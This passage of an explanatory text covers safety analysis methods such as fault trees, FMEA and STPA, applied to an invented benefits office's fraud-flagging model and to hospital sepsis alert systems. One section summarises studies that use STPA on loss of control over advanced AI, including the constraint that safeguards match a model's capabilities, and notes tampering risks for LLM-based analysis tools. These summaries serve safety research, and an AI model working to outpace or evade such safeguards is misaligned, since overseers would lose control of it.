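Engineers have used two such methods for more than half a century. A fault tree starts from an accident and works down through the failures that could combine to cause it. For example, if a machine has two independent brakes and each fails once in 1,000 stops, both will fail about once in a million stops. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works up from the parts. The analyst lists the ways each part or step could fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first.

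The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that such methods suit machines whose parts behave the same way in the system as they do alone and do not affect one another through feedback. Software often breaks these assumptions. It does not wear out at random like a brake pad, and it can cause an accident by doing exactly what its designers specified.

One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which had sensors in its legs to signal when it had landed so that the software could shut down the engines. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors registered a touchdown, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected the legs to produce false signals, but nobody had written a requirement for the software to ignore them. In another example, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled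 any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked as designed, but it also disabled cars being carried on the local ferries, and tow trucks had to haul them ashore.

The vendor's update has a similar effect on the benefits office. A fault tree for wrong refusals would multiply the number of honest people the model flags by the share of them whom caseworkers wrongly refuse. If the analyst kept the 10% error rate assumed for careful reviews, the tree would predict about ten wrong refusals a day after the update, but hurried reviews produce 29. The prediction is too low because the caseworkers' error rate depends on how many flags the model sends them. An analyst could add this dependence to the tree only if they already suspected it.

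### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes safety as an emergent property, one that arises from the way parts interact. For example, whether a 10% flagging rate is safe depends on how many people will review the flags. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as a problem of control. Designers, managers and regulators try to keep a system within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident can happen when their controls do not keep it there. These controls include laws, insurance and workplace culture as well as safety devices.

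A controller may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. It gives commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. It chooses its commands using a process model, which consists of beliefs about the current situation in a person and equivalent stored values in software. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, analyses the lander crash in these terms. The sensors sent a false touchdown signal, so the software's process model indicated that the craft had landed, and the software disabled the thrusters, as it should have done after a real landing.

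STAMP owes much to Jens Rasmussen, whose ideas also underlie cognitive work analysis. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the control of a dangerous process as a hierarchy, with government at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, the staff and the work itself. Laws, policies and plans pass down the hierarchy, and incident reports and reviews pass up. A different academic discipline studies each level, from political science at the top to engineering at the bottom. Rasmussen thought that nobody could understand the whole by adding these disciplines' findings together, and he wanted researchers to follow one particular hazard through all the levels.

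His example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and crew had each made decisions that seemed sensible locally, but none of them could see how those decisions combined. Leveson turned this ladder into a network of control loops that an analyst can check one at a time.

### Losses and hazards in the benefits office

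System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. It has four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen.

A loss is anything that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, so claimants' losses count even though claimants are neither staff nor users. The benefits office might begin with two:

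- L-1: An honest claimant suffers hardship or distress.
- L-2: Public money goes to people who are not entitled to it.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a defined loss under unfavourable conditions. If the office wrongly refuses a claimant who has savings, she may come to little harm while she appeals. Another claimant may lose his home. The office cannot control how much its claimants have saved, but it can control its refusals, so the wrong refusal is the hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten at most. The office could start with three:

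- H-1: An honest claimant goes without a payment that is due. (L-1)
- H-2: More flags are waiting than caseworkers have time to review in full. (L-1, L-2)
- H-3: A fraudulent claim goes to payment without a full review. (L-2)

The four frauds a day that the model misses fall under H-3. An office that was used to them might leave them out of a variance analysis, but STPA includes them because it starts from losses.

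The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. For H-2, the number of flags waiting must not exceed the number that caseworkers can review in full. If it does, a second constraint requires the office to find out and act before honest claimants lose money. Neither constraint specifies a remedy, since choosing one this early might rule out a better one.

### From the ministry to the claimant

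The control structure shows who or what directs whom, and what feedback comes back. Analysts usually draw it with authority at the top, commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. In words, the benefits office looks like this:

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Managers | Set rules; set the budget | Yearly totals of claims paid and refused |
| Managers | Caseworkers | Set targets; set staffing | Length of the queue, number of refusals, share of flags overturned |
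| Managers | Vendor | Agree the contract | The vendor's own accuracy reports |
| Vendor | Model | Release an update | Tests on old claims |
| Computer unit | Model | Install an update; restore an old version | Whether the software is running |
| Model and case-file software | Payments | Hold a payment; release a payment | Claim data, caseworkers' decisions |
| Caseworkers | Claims | Ask for evidence; clear; refuse | Documents, phone calls with claimants |
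| Appeals panel | Caseworkers' decisions | Reverse a decision | The claimant's appeal, the case file |

Claimants are at the bottom. They can send information up by answering the phone or by appealing, but they direct nobody.

The table records only the channels that exist. Commands in it may be ignored, and feedback may arrive late or wrong. The table still shows some gaps. Nobody tells the vendor which flags were false, and neither the caseworkers nor the managers receive the panel's findings. Responsibility modelling would identify some of these gaps as duties that nobody holds.

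The method also works on national institutions. *Pharmacovigilance strategy* describes analyses that used STAMP to examine how American drug regulation allowed the sale of Vioxx, a painkiller that killed an estimated 27,000 people.

### Four unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when the system needs it; gives it when it would do harm; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The fourth applies only to actions with a duration, such as braking or holding back a payment. Leveson and Thomas say the four categories are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe control action belongs to one of them, though an analyst may still miss some.

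| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The computer unit does not restore the old version when an update has doubled the false flags | H-2 |
| Given when harmful | UCA-2: Managers order caseworkers to clear every flag the same day when there are more flags than hours for full reviews | H-1, H-3 |
| Wrong time or order | UCA-3: The computer unit installs an update before anyone has tested it on old claims | H-2 |
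| Wrong duration | UCA-4: The case-file software goes on holding a payment after a caseworker has cleared the claimant | H-1 |

Each entry names the controller, the command and the circumstances that make the command unsafe. The circumstances matter because ordering staff to clear the queue is reasonable on a day with 65 flags. The entry should describe the actual circumstances, not what the controller believes them to be. Mistaken beliefs are considered in the next step, as possible causes.

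### How a manager comes to give the wrong order

A loss scenario explains why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not work. For UCA-2, suppose nobody tells the managers about the update. In the first week, caseworkers hurry in order to keep the queue down. On the error rates assumed earlier, the daily figures change like this:

| | Before the update | After, with hurried reviews |
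|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 19.3 | 40.6 |
| Frauds among the refusals | 14.4 | 11.2 |
| Honest claimants among the refusals | 4.9 | 29.4 |
| Share of flags overturned | 70% | 64% |

The manager's reports contain only the top and bottom rows. Refusals have doubled, and caseworkers are overturning a smaller share of flags. The manager concludes that the model has improved and is catching a wave of fraud, and orders caseworkers to clear every flag the same day to keep up the pace. But fraud has not increased, and the office is stopping less of it than before.

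The figures in the reports are accurate but misleading, because they do not separate fraudulent claimants from honest ones. Appeals would distinguish the two, but they take weeks and go to a panel that does not report to the manager, so retraining the manager would achieve little.

The analyst also looks for ways a safe command could fail. For example, the computer unit might restore the old version of the model on Tuesday afternoon, but an automatic process might reinstall the update overnight.

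These scenarios lead to safety requirements:

1. Managers must not require same-day clearance when there are more flags than the staff on duty can review in full. The limit is 70 with five caseworkers and 56 with four. (UCA-2)
2. When flags exceed the limit, the software must tell managers and caseworkers the same day, and show how many claims came in. (UCA-1, UCA-2)
3. The computer unit must compare both versions of the model on old claims before it installs an update. It must also be able to restore the old version within a day and keep the update from reinstalling itself. (UCA-1, UCA-3)
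4. The appeals panel must send its results to caseworkers and managers every week. (UCA-2)
5. Each week, someone other than the original caseworker must review 20 refusals again in full and report the result to managers. (UCA-2)
6. The software must release a payment as soon as a caseworker clears the claimant. (UCA-4)

The fifth requirement would probably have corrected the manager's belief soonest. About five in every 20 refusals were wrong before the update, and about 14 were wrong after it. Even an imperfect second reviewer would notice a change that large within a week. The reviews would take ten hours. The caseworkers can spare that in a normal week but not after a bad update, so the managers would have to find the time elsewhere.

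Variance analysis had already traced the extra flags to the vendor. STPA also covers the managers, whose orders can be hazardous, and explains why a competent manager might give a harmful one.

### Dobbe's lessons for AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. Three of them are that reliable software is not necessarily safe, that operators' errors are a product of their surroundings, and that blame gets in the way of safety. Dobbe's main complaint is that much technical work on AI safety considers only the model. For instance, developers can adjust a model that predicts crime until it passes a statistical test of fairness, but police may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. The records of those arrests then become training data for the next model, creating a feedback loop that an analyst who studied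 only the model would miss.

Dobbe also discusses a real case that closely resembles the invented benefits office, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that officials had used a risk classification system. Dobbe finds that none of the conditions for safe control was in place. The system influenced decisions about families, but it used illegitimate inputs, took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguard against false accusations. Dobbe argues that if the designers had treated harm to families as part of the process they were controlling, they would have seen the need for a proper way to contest an accusation.

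That seems right, but Dobbe made this diagnosis after the scandal. It does not show that an analyst working for the tax authority beforehand would have drawn the boundary widely enough, or that anyone would have listened.

### Practitioners and text-to-image models

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, showed FMEA and STPA to 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. The participants liked the structure of both methods, since their own practice was often improvised. Many thought STPA was better at placing a model among the people and decisions around it, and liked that it began with stakeholders and losses. They were less sure where to draw a system's boundary, especially for a general-purpose model with no fixed use. One product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person".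 Several wanted evidence that STPA worked before they would try it. These were first impressions from interviews that mostly lasted an hour.

The same group then tried both methods on software that generates images from text. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such models. They examined how a company prepares the training data and combines the model with other software, and how artists use the product.

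For the training data, FMEA identified 22 possible failures and STPA identified 22 unsafe control actions. Both showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words or words used by particular social groups, which could make the product worse for artists from those groups. Only STPA showed that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. FMEA examined only the data-processing steps, not communication between teams. STPA treated the teams as controllers, so it covered the timing of their messages.

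This comparison is useful but small. One researcher led all the analyses, so ideas from one method may have carried over to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

### Loss of control over advanced AI

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to the possibility that people might lose control of an advanced AI system. It points out that each AI in a system might operate exactly as its developers trained it and the result could still be hazardous. Testing the models one at a time would not reveal such a hazard.

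*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses the hazard that a deployed model's capabilities exceed its safeguards. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. If they do not, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. This is clear enough to assign to someone, but that person needs a reliable way to measure the model's capabilities, which STPA does not provide.

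*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends STPA for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It argues that without a systematic search for hazards, nobody can be very confident that a safety case has left out nothing important. This is a good reason to use a systematic method, though not necessarily STPA.

### Language models as hazard analysts

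STPA produces a lot of text. Checking 20 control actions for the four types of unsafe action can give 80 results, and looking for four kinds of scenario behind each result can give 320 scenarios. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to draft these lists for an aircraft's wheel brakes, an example from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios to be correct and useful. Two earlier studies had found that about half of such output, or less, was correct.

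The figure for scenarios overstates GPT-4o's performance. The prompt included hazards from unrelated systems, such as a satellite that could not collect data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. The judges marked all 22 as correct and useful, although an engineer working on brakes would have little use for them. The handbook's example may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

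The same researchers had more convincing success using the model to check five of the handbook's examples. They asked it which hazards could lead to which losses, and it linked the needless exposure of a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a non-patient, an obvious connection that the handbook had left out.

A language model that helps with hazard analysis can itself create hazards. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an AI tool for STPA and then applied STPA to the tool. They found hazards that an ordinary analysis of brakes or pumps would not raise. For example, someone might tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis, or the tool might release a report that still contained known errors. In response, they made the tool block such reports unless an engineer gives a written reason. For every command, the tool also creates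 a space for each of the four types of unsafe action, and the language model must either fill the space or explain why that type does not apply.

The quality of the analysis still depended on the language model. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models recovered all eight principles that Tetteh and colleagues had derived for governing such tools, while a weaker pair recovered three. A program counted a principle as recovered if the text contained certain word patterns, so the scores measure whether a subject came up, not how well the analysis handled it.

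### Does STPA find more than other methods?

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA cost much less than older methods and found all the scenarios they found, plus many more, usually involving software or accidents in which nothing failed. In slides for the systems engineering body INCOSE, Leveson also cites controlled studies in which STPA found more causes. These are the developers' own summaries, and the number of scenarios is a doubtful measure because a longer list isn't necessarily better. Rismani and colleagues found little difference in numbers or effort. Their lists for the training data were equally long, and each analysis took 10 to 12 hours whichever method they used.

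The developers' best evidence for STPA comes from some comparisons in which the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about. According to Leveson and Thomas, only STPA identified the cause. This is a fair test, because the analysts could not work backwards from the answer and the scenario was known to be possible, having already happened. More such tests by people with no stake in the method would be valuable.

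There seems to be no good evidence that organisations using STPA have fewer accidents. The effect is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare and companies that adopt a demanding new method probably differ from others in other ways too. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes the closest evidence, a pilot study at Google. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but it is Google's own judgement about what might have happened.

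### Dependence on the analyst

Two analysts can draw different control structures for the same office. One might leave out the ministry, and the other might treat the vendor as part of the environment. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* used STPA to look for errors by the robot's users. It notes that analysts have to adapt the method to each task and should expect to assess more variables than with older methods.

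Defenders reply that STPA tolerates some mistakes. If an analyst records a command as feedback, the search for unsafe commands will miss it, but the later search for missing or late feedback should lead to the same scenario. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, also offers a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers see what is missing. Neither reply helps if the analyst has left out a controller.

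Analysts may be most likely to leave out factors that involve powerful people. *Examining Coroners' Recommendations for Health and Safety Management*, a study of ageing lorry drivers based on STAMP, notes that safety research tends to identify few contributing factors at the upper levels of a system. In the benefits office, an analyst who reports to the managers might hesitate to list the managers' targets as a hazard. Dobbe warns that any such model can reinforce existing power relations, and wants vulnerable people to take part when designers draw it up. A claimant who took part would probably ask who sets the targets.

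A more basic doubt is whether an institution is enough like a machine for the analysis to work. *Safety management* holds that control requires a model of the system, a way to observe it, a way to influence it and a way to rank outcomes. People's reactions are hard to predict, so the model is often poor. Caseworkers who learn that a colleague will recheck 20 refusals a week may become more careful, or may start approving doubtful claims to stay out of trouble. Leveson and Thomas include disobedience by controllers among the things to analyse, but the analyst still has to imagine what people might do instead.

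### Cost and probabilities

The table for the benefits office lists 14 commands, which could produce 56 unsafe control actions and 224 scenarios. At 15 minutes each, the scenarios alone would take one person 56 hours, or eight working days. Defenders of the method recommend starting with the worst losses and stopping when further work no longer seems worthwhile. The office would probably get most of the benefit from analysing the few commands that involve the update and the targets. Language models can cut drafting time, but somebody still has to decide which scenarios are credible.

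STPA is a worst-case analysis and does not estimate probabilities, so the office cannot use it to decide whether to spend its next ten hours rechecking refusals or testing updates. Leveson and Thomas reply that failures of software and people are not random in the way the older calculations require. This is a fair criticism of invented probabilities, and FMEA's scores have a similar weakness, because a severity of 10 and a likelihood of 2 give the same product as a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 10. Without probabilities, the office can still rank STPA's scenarios by the seriousness of the losses they lead to.

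However, an office with a fixed budget has to compare risks, and it can measure some of them. Once the office has used STPA to identify hurried reviews as a danger, it can measure the error rate by slipping old claims into the queue. It makes sense to choose what to measure using STPA and then apply ordinary statistics to the results to decide what to fix first.

### When the control structure changes

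A control structure describes the office as it was when the diagram was drawn. If a new manager stopped reading the weekly appeal results, or the vendor started installing updates directly and bypassed the computer unit's test, the diagram would still show both safeguards.

Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to revise their work as a system changes, and Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and systems for reporting problems, so that people find out when the diagram is wrong. This work takes time that a small office may not have. A quicker rule would be to repeat the relevant part of the analysis whenever the model, the targets or the staffing changes. For the vendor's update, somebody would have to tell the analyst about the change, and the analyst would then recheck the computer unit's two commands and the managers' targets, which might take an afternoon.

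## Adapting work and AI to each other after deployment

Cherns's principle of incompletion, that design never finishes, becomes clear once an AI component is in use. Vendors update their models, the claims or patients that a model scores change over time, and users find their own ways of working with the component, which researchers call appropriation. According to *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, appropriation includes negotiating how to use a tool, tailoring it, and going beyond what its designers and managers intended.

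Managers' rules change in use too. A rule affects daily work only once it becomes a convention, a pattern of behaviour that group members expect from one another because it helps them coordinate. In the benefits office, staff are supposed to spend 30 minutes on every flag, but the convention may be to skim the flags on seasonal workers. A recruit who spends the full half-hour on those flags will probably hear from a colleague that nobody bothers. Stricter rules are unlikely to prevent such conventions, and some are improvements. Managers need a way to discover them and decide which to keep.

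### From an override to a change

In the benefits office, a feedback loop might work like this:

1. Record the override. A caseworker who clears a claimant picks a reason from a short list, such as "seasonal earnings". Complaints and successful appeals go into the same record.
2. Count the reasons. One override means little, but dozens in a week with the same reason form a pattern.
3. Interpret the pattern with several specialists. A caseworker knows that fruit pickers earn most of their income in a few months. A data analyst can see that the model treats a sudden jump in earnings as suspicious. Someone who knows the claim form points out that it never asks about seasonal contracts.
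4. Decide what to change. The vendor could adjust the model, the office could add a question to the form, or managers could permit shorter reviews for these flags.
5. Test the change on old claims, then try it for a limited period.
6. Tell the people it affects, including the vendor and the appeals panel.

An override records a caseworker's judgement, which may be wrong. If caseworkers have been skimming these flags, their overrides show only what they believe about seasonal workers, and a vendor that retrained the model on them would build that habit into the software. Suppose 12 of the 65 flags a day fall on seasonal workers, or 60 in a five-day week. Caseworkers could review all 60 in full for one week, which in theory takes no extra time. If none proved fraudulent, the true share would probably be below 5%, and dropping these flags would free six hours a day. Dishonest claimants might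 then start describing themselves as seasonal workers, so the office should keep reviewing a few of the flags.

### Car parts and pumps

Herrmann studied two companies that use predictive maintenance, in which software analyses sensor data to warn of faults before a machine breaks down. One company, the chassis division of a German car maker, had about 1,500 staff and was still setting up its system. Staff had written rules based on experience, and the software warned a plant operator whenever a reading crossed a threshold. Many warnings were false, but every warning required a trip to inspect the machine, so operators saved them up and dealt with the most urgent first. When a warning proved unfounded, or a machine broke down without one, operators and specialists had to reconsider the thresholds. The project team came to think machine learning could replace the staff's rules.

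The other company makes pumps and monitors them for its customers. Its software combines threshold rules with a machine-learning component that picks out unusual readings, including signs of new kinds of fault. Service technicians and data analysts investigate these readings together. When they understand the cause, they protect the customer's pump and add a rule to the older, rule-based software, which can then show exactly why it raised an alarm. Herrmann concedes that translating the AI's findings into rules may look like unproductive extra work, but it left the staff feeling in control. Analysts also meet the software's developers every week to improve it.

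Herrmann draws on these cases and the literature to describe ten patterns for fitting AI into an organisation. Two of them give opposite answers about who may adjust the system. Managers at the car maker considered allowing only a few "key users" to do so, because they feared operators would change the thresholds to avoid maintenance work. Operators replied that key users would know too little about individual machines. In the bottom-up pattern, operators can try a change at once, and a team of operators, foremen and specialists checks it against past cases before making it permanent. This uses more of what people know, but managers may find it hard to follow who decided what.

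In another pattern, staff develop explanations together. A data analyst shows which readings triggered an alarm, and a technician judges whether they indicate a fault or something rare but harmless. In the "sparring partner" pattern, staff work out their own solution before asking the AI for one, then compare the two. The "powerful tool" pattern requires the least organisation because one operator uses the AI and draws conclusions alone, but that operator may struggle with the AI's complexity.

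### The organisation in the loop

People discussing AI often recommend keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person can intervene in what the system does. Herrmann argues that the organisation must be in the loop as well. An operator can ignore a false alarm, but the service team needs to know why, or it may send someone to repair a healthy machine. Somebody also has to notice if operators keep overriding the same alarm and arrange for a permanent fix. Managers have to allow time for this, and colleagues have to welcome challenges to the AI.

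All this takes effort, which Herrmann divides into eight dimensions. He describes four levels for each, and the table lists the lowest and highest.

| Dimension | Little or no effort | Very high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | AI supports separate, individual tasks | Firms redesign processes they share with partners |
| Other technology | AI stands alone | Staff regularly improve other systems with what they learn from AI |
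| Teams | AI has no role in teams | AI helps to coordinate teamwork |
| Quality management | Tests at the start | Continuous checks in all relevant processes |
| Explanations | Needed only at the introduction | Used throughout the firm and to justify decisions to partners |
| Improving the AI | The supplier sends new versions | The whole company works on it continuously |
| Discussing experience | Not planned | Systematic, across the company and with partners |
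| Learning | Initial training only | Continuous, across the company and with partners |

The benefits office began near the low end on most rows, which helps explain why nobody noticed when an update doubled its false flags. The high end would be too much for five caseworkers. Herrmann thinks the effort is more worthwhile for organisations that want continuous improvement, and accepts that others may prefer to wait for more reliable AI.

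The study is a better source of options than of evidence about which ones work. Herrmann drew on company documents and four interviews at the car maker, and many of the arrangements people described were proposals. Three of the ten patterns, including the sparring partner and the powerful tool, come mainly from the literature. Herrmann says that neither the patterns nor the dimensions have empirical support. His hypothesis that more organisational effort brings a company closer to human-centred AI is also partly true by definition, because the goals include learning and human control, and much of the effort consists of providing them. To show that the effort is worthwhile, someone would have to compare breakdowns, costs or staff turnover in companies that did and did not make it.

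### Two sepsis alerts

Many American hospitals use software to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. They use it because prompt treatment can save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise early.

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would score higher than a randomly chosen patient without it about 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

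- Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%).
- It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis (12%).
- In 183 stays, it identified sepsis in a patient who had not received antibiotics in time.

About one alert in 38 therefore pointed to a patient whose treatment was late. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model partly learned to predict what clinicians had already noticed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model.

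Duke University Hospital in North Carolina took a different approach with Sepsis Watch, which it launched in November 2018. An earlier alert system at Duke had caused alert fatigue among staff without improving outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how doctors, nurses and data scientists worked together to design a new model and the work around it. Alerts went to rapid response nurses, who already treated deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. The nurse on duty checked a list of emergency patients and phoned the doctor about each one who had sepsis or was at high risk. If the doctor confirmed sepsis, the nurse tracked whether the patient received the recommended tests and treatments on time.

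The team set the alert threshold partly to suit the nurses, so that there would be no more than about four high-risk alerts an hour. It ran the model silently for three months before the launch. In the last four weeks before the launch, it spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses and the emergency doctors, who had rarely worked together.

The team kept making changes after the launch. Nurses had been phoning a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass messages on, so the team had them phone the patient's own nurse instead. Nurses also began keeping notes on a paper form. The designers learned from the form what the software lacked and gave the next version more room for comments. A committee of doctors, nurses and administrators approved the changes and received weekly figures on treatment.

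The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting trainees. The benefits office's five caseworkers together spend roughly that long on reviews in a year.

### What happened to Duke's patients?

Duke compared treatment before and after the launch of Sepsis Watch. Its planners had considered randomising patients, but the same few nurses would have had to treat some patients with the software and others without it. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes at the hospital.

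DIHI's *Sepsis Watch™*, a page from the Duke institute that developed the system, reports that compliance with the three-hour treatment bundle doubled during the pilot from the average of the previous two years. A bundle is a set of tests and treatments that patients should receive together, and American hospitals report their compliance to the government. In the baseline figures in Sendak and colleagues, however, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis already received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. That share could not double, so the two figures must measure different things.

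BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists the study as completed in July 2019 with 32,003 participants. The trial was to measure deaths among other outcomes, but its results seem to be unpublished.

Better compliance with the sepsis bundle may not have saved lives. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle* (Ford et al., 2025) reviewed 17 observational studies and found no moderate- or high-quality evidence linking the bundle to lower mortality. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studied 114 hospitals before and after the government began to measure compliance. Lactate testing increased, but the share of patients who died or went to a hospice did not change.

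### The model or the routine?

The Michigan study tested predictions, whereas Duke reported on treatment. Partly for this reason, the studies do not support the conclusion that Duke succeeded because it redesigned the work while Epic's customers only installed software.

Duke probably also had a better model. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, applied Duke's model to the records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio, without Duke's nursing routines, and found AUCs from 0.906 to 0.960. These figures are not directly comparable with Epic's 0.63, because the model's developers ran the test themselves, used past records, and covered emergency visits instead of whole hospital stays. But the results suggest that the model's accuracy did not depend on the nurses.

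Epic's second model, released in 2022, predicted sepsis better than the first without any redesign of the work. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the new model to its own records. The new model's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The hospitals switched models but did not otherwise change how they handled alerts.

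The new model still produced many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's setting could get very different results. The study may also have somewhat overstated the model's accuracy, because its definition of sepsis required clinicians to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do so. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small because sepsis rates did not change. They did not test whether patient outcomes improved.

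The best evidence for organisational design comes from a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reports that for 285 emergency patients with sepsis, a warning appeared in their record and a pharmacist got an automatic message, while 313 others received standard care. The warnings cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the warning group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The difference in hospital deaths was not statistically significant, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe.

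The warning apparently used Epic's original score. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, told Case Western Reserve University that recent studies had tested "that score" in isolation, which was not how hospitals would use it. If the warning did use the original score, even a rather poor prediction can help when it reaches someone who can act on it. But the trial tested the warning and the pharmacist's message together, so it can't show how much the pharmacist contributed.

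Another sepsis model, COMPOSER, sent its alerts to nurses, who decided whether to involve a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that nurses did so for about 55% of alerts, and that those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. According to Physician's Weekly, the death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points in a before-and-after study of 6,217 patients at two emergency departments. The study ran from 2021 to 2023, when the pandemic was also changing hospitals and their patients.

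Researchers could measure the value of the routine by giving several hospitals the same model and randomly choosing which ones also get a dedicated nurse. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to think that both the model and the routine matter, in unknown proportion.

### Do firms gain more from AI if they redesign the work?

Advocates of redesign often say that it makes organisations more effective. Winby and Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)*, say that organisations which build human-centred AI into their strategy "tend to demonstrate enhanced effectiveness". Even if that is true, the redesign may not be the cause. Profitable firms with good managers can afford both AI and reorganisation, and a firm may reorganise because its AI has already succeeded. Either would make redesign look useful even if it contributed nothing.

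Economists met the same problem with earlier computers. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied several hundred large American firms. Computers were more strongly associated with higher productivity in firms that also gave workers broader jobs, more say in decisions and self-managing teams. Socio-technical designers would expect this, but the researchers surveyed each firm's organisation only once, so they could not establish whether the computers or these work practices came first.

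Company takeovers are a better test, because the new owner brings its own way of managing to an existing workplace. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) found that British workplaces got more out of their computers after American multinationals bought them than after other multinationals did. It traced the advantage to how American firms hired, promoted and rewarded people. Reverse causation is less of a concern here, though buyers may still have picked workplaces that were about to improve. The result is also stronger evidence for the importance of management than for self-regulating groups.

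*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) used census data on American manufacturers to try to separate the effect of adopting AI from differences between the firms that adopt it and those that don't. Productivity fell at first after adoption. Earlier adopters grew faster over time, but this result covers only firms that survived, so it may overstate the long-run benefit. Older businesses lost most in the short run, partly because they abandoned structured management practices, such as tracking production targets, when they brought in AI. The study suggests that some organisational changes can make results worse, and that a firm that judges the results after a few months may mostly be measuring the disruption. It does not directly compare firms that redesigned jobs with firms that only installed software.

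## How organisations lose their safeguards

An organisation can have good rules for testing updates, reviewing decisions and reporting problems, and still stop following them. Often people skip a safeguard once under pressure, nothing bad happens, and skipping it becomes the usual practice without anyone deciding to abandon it.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

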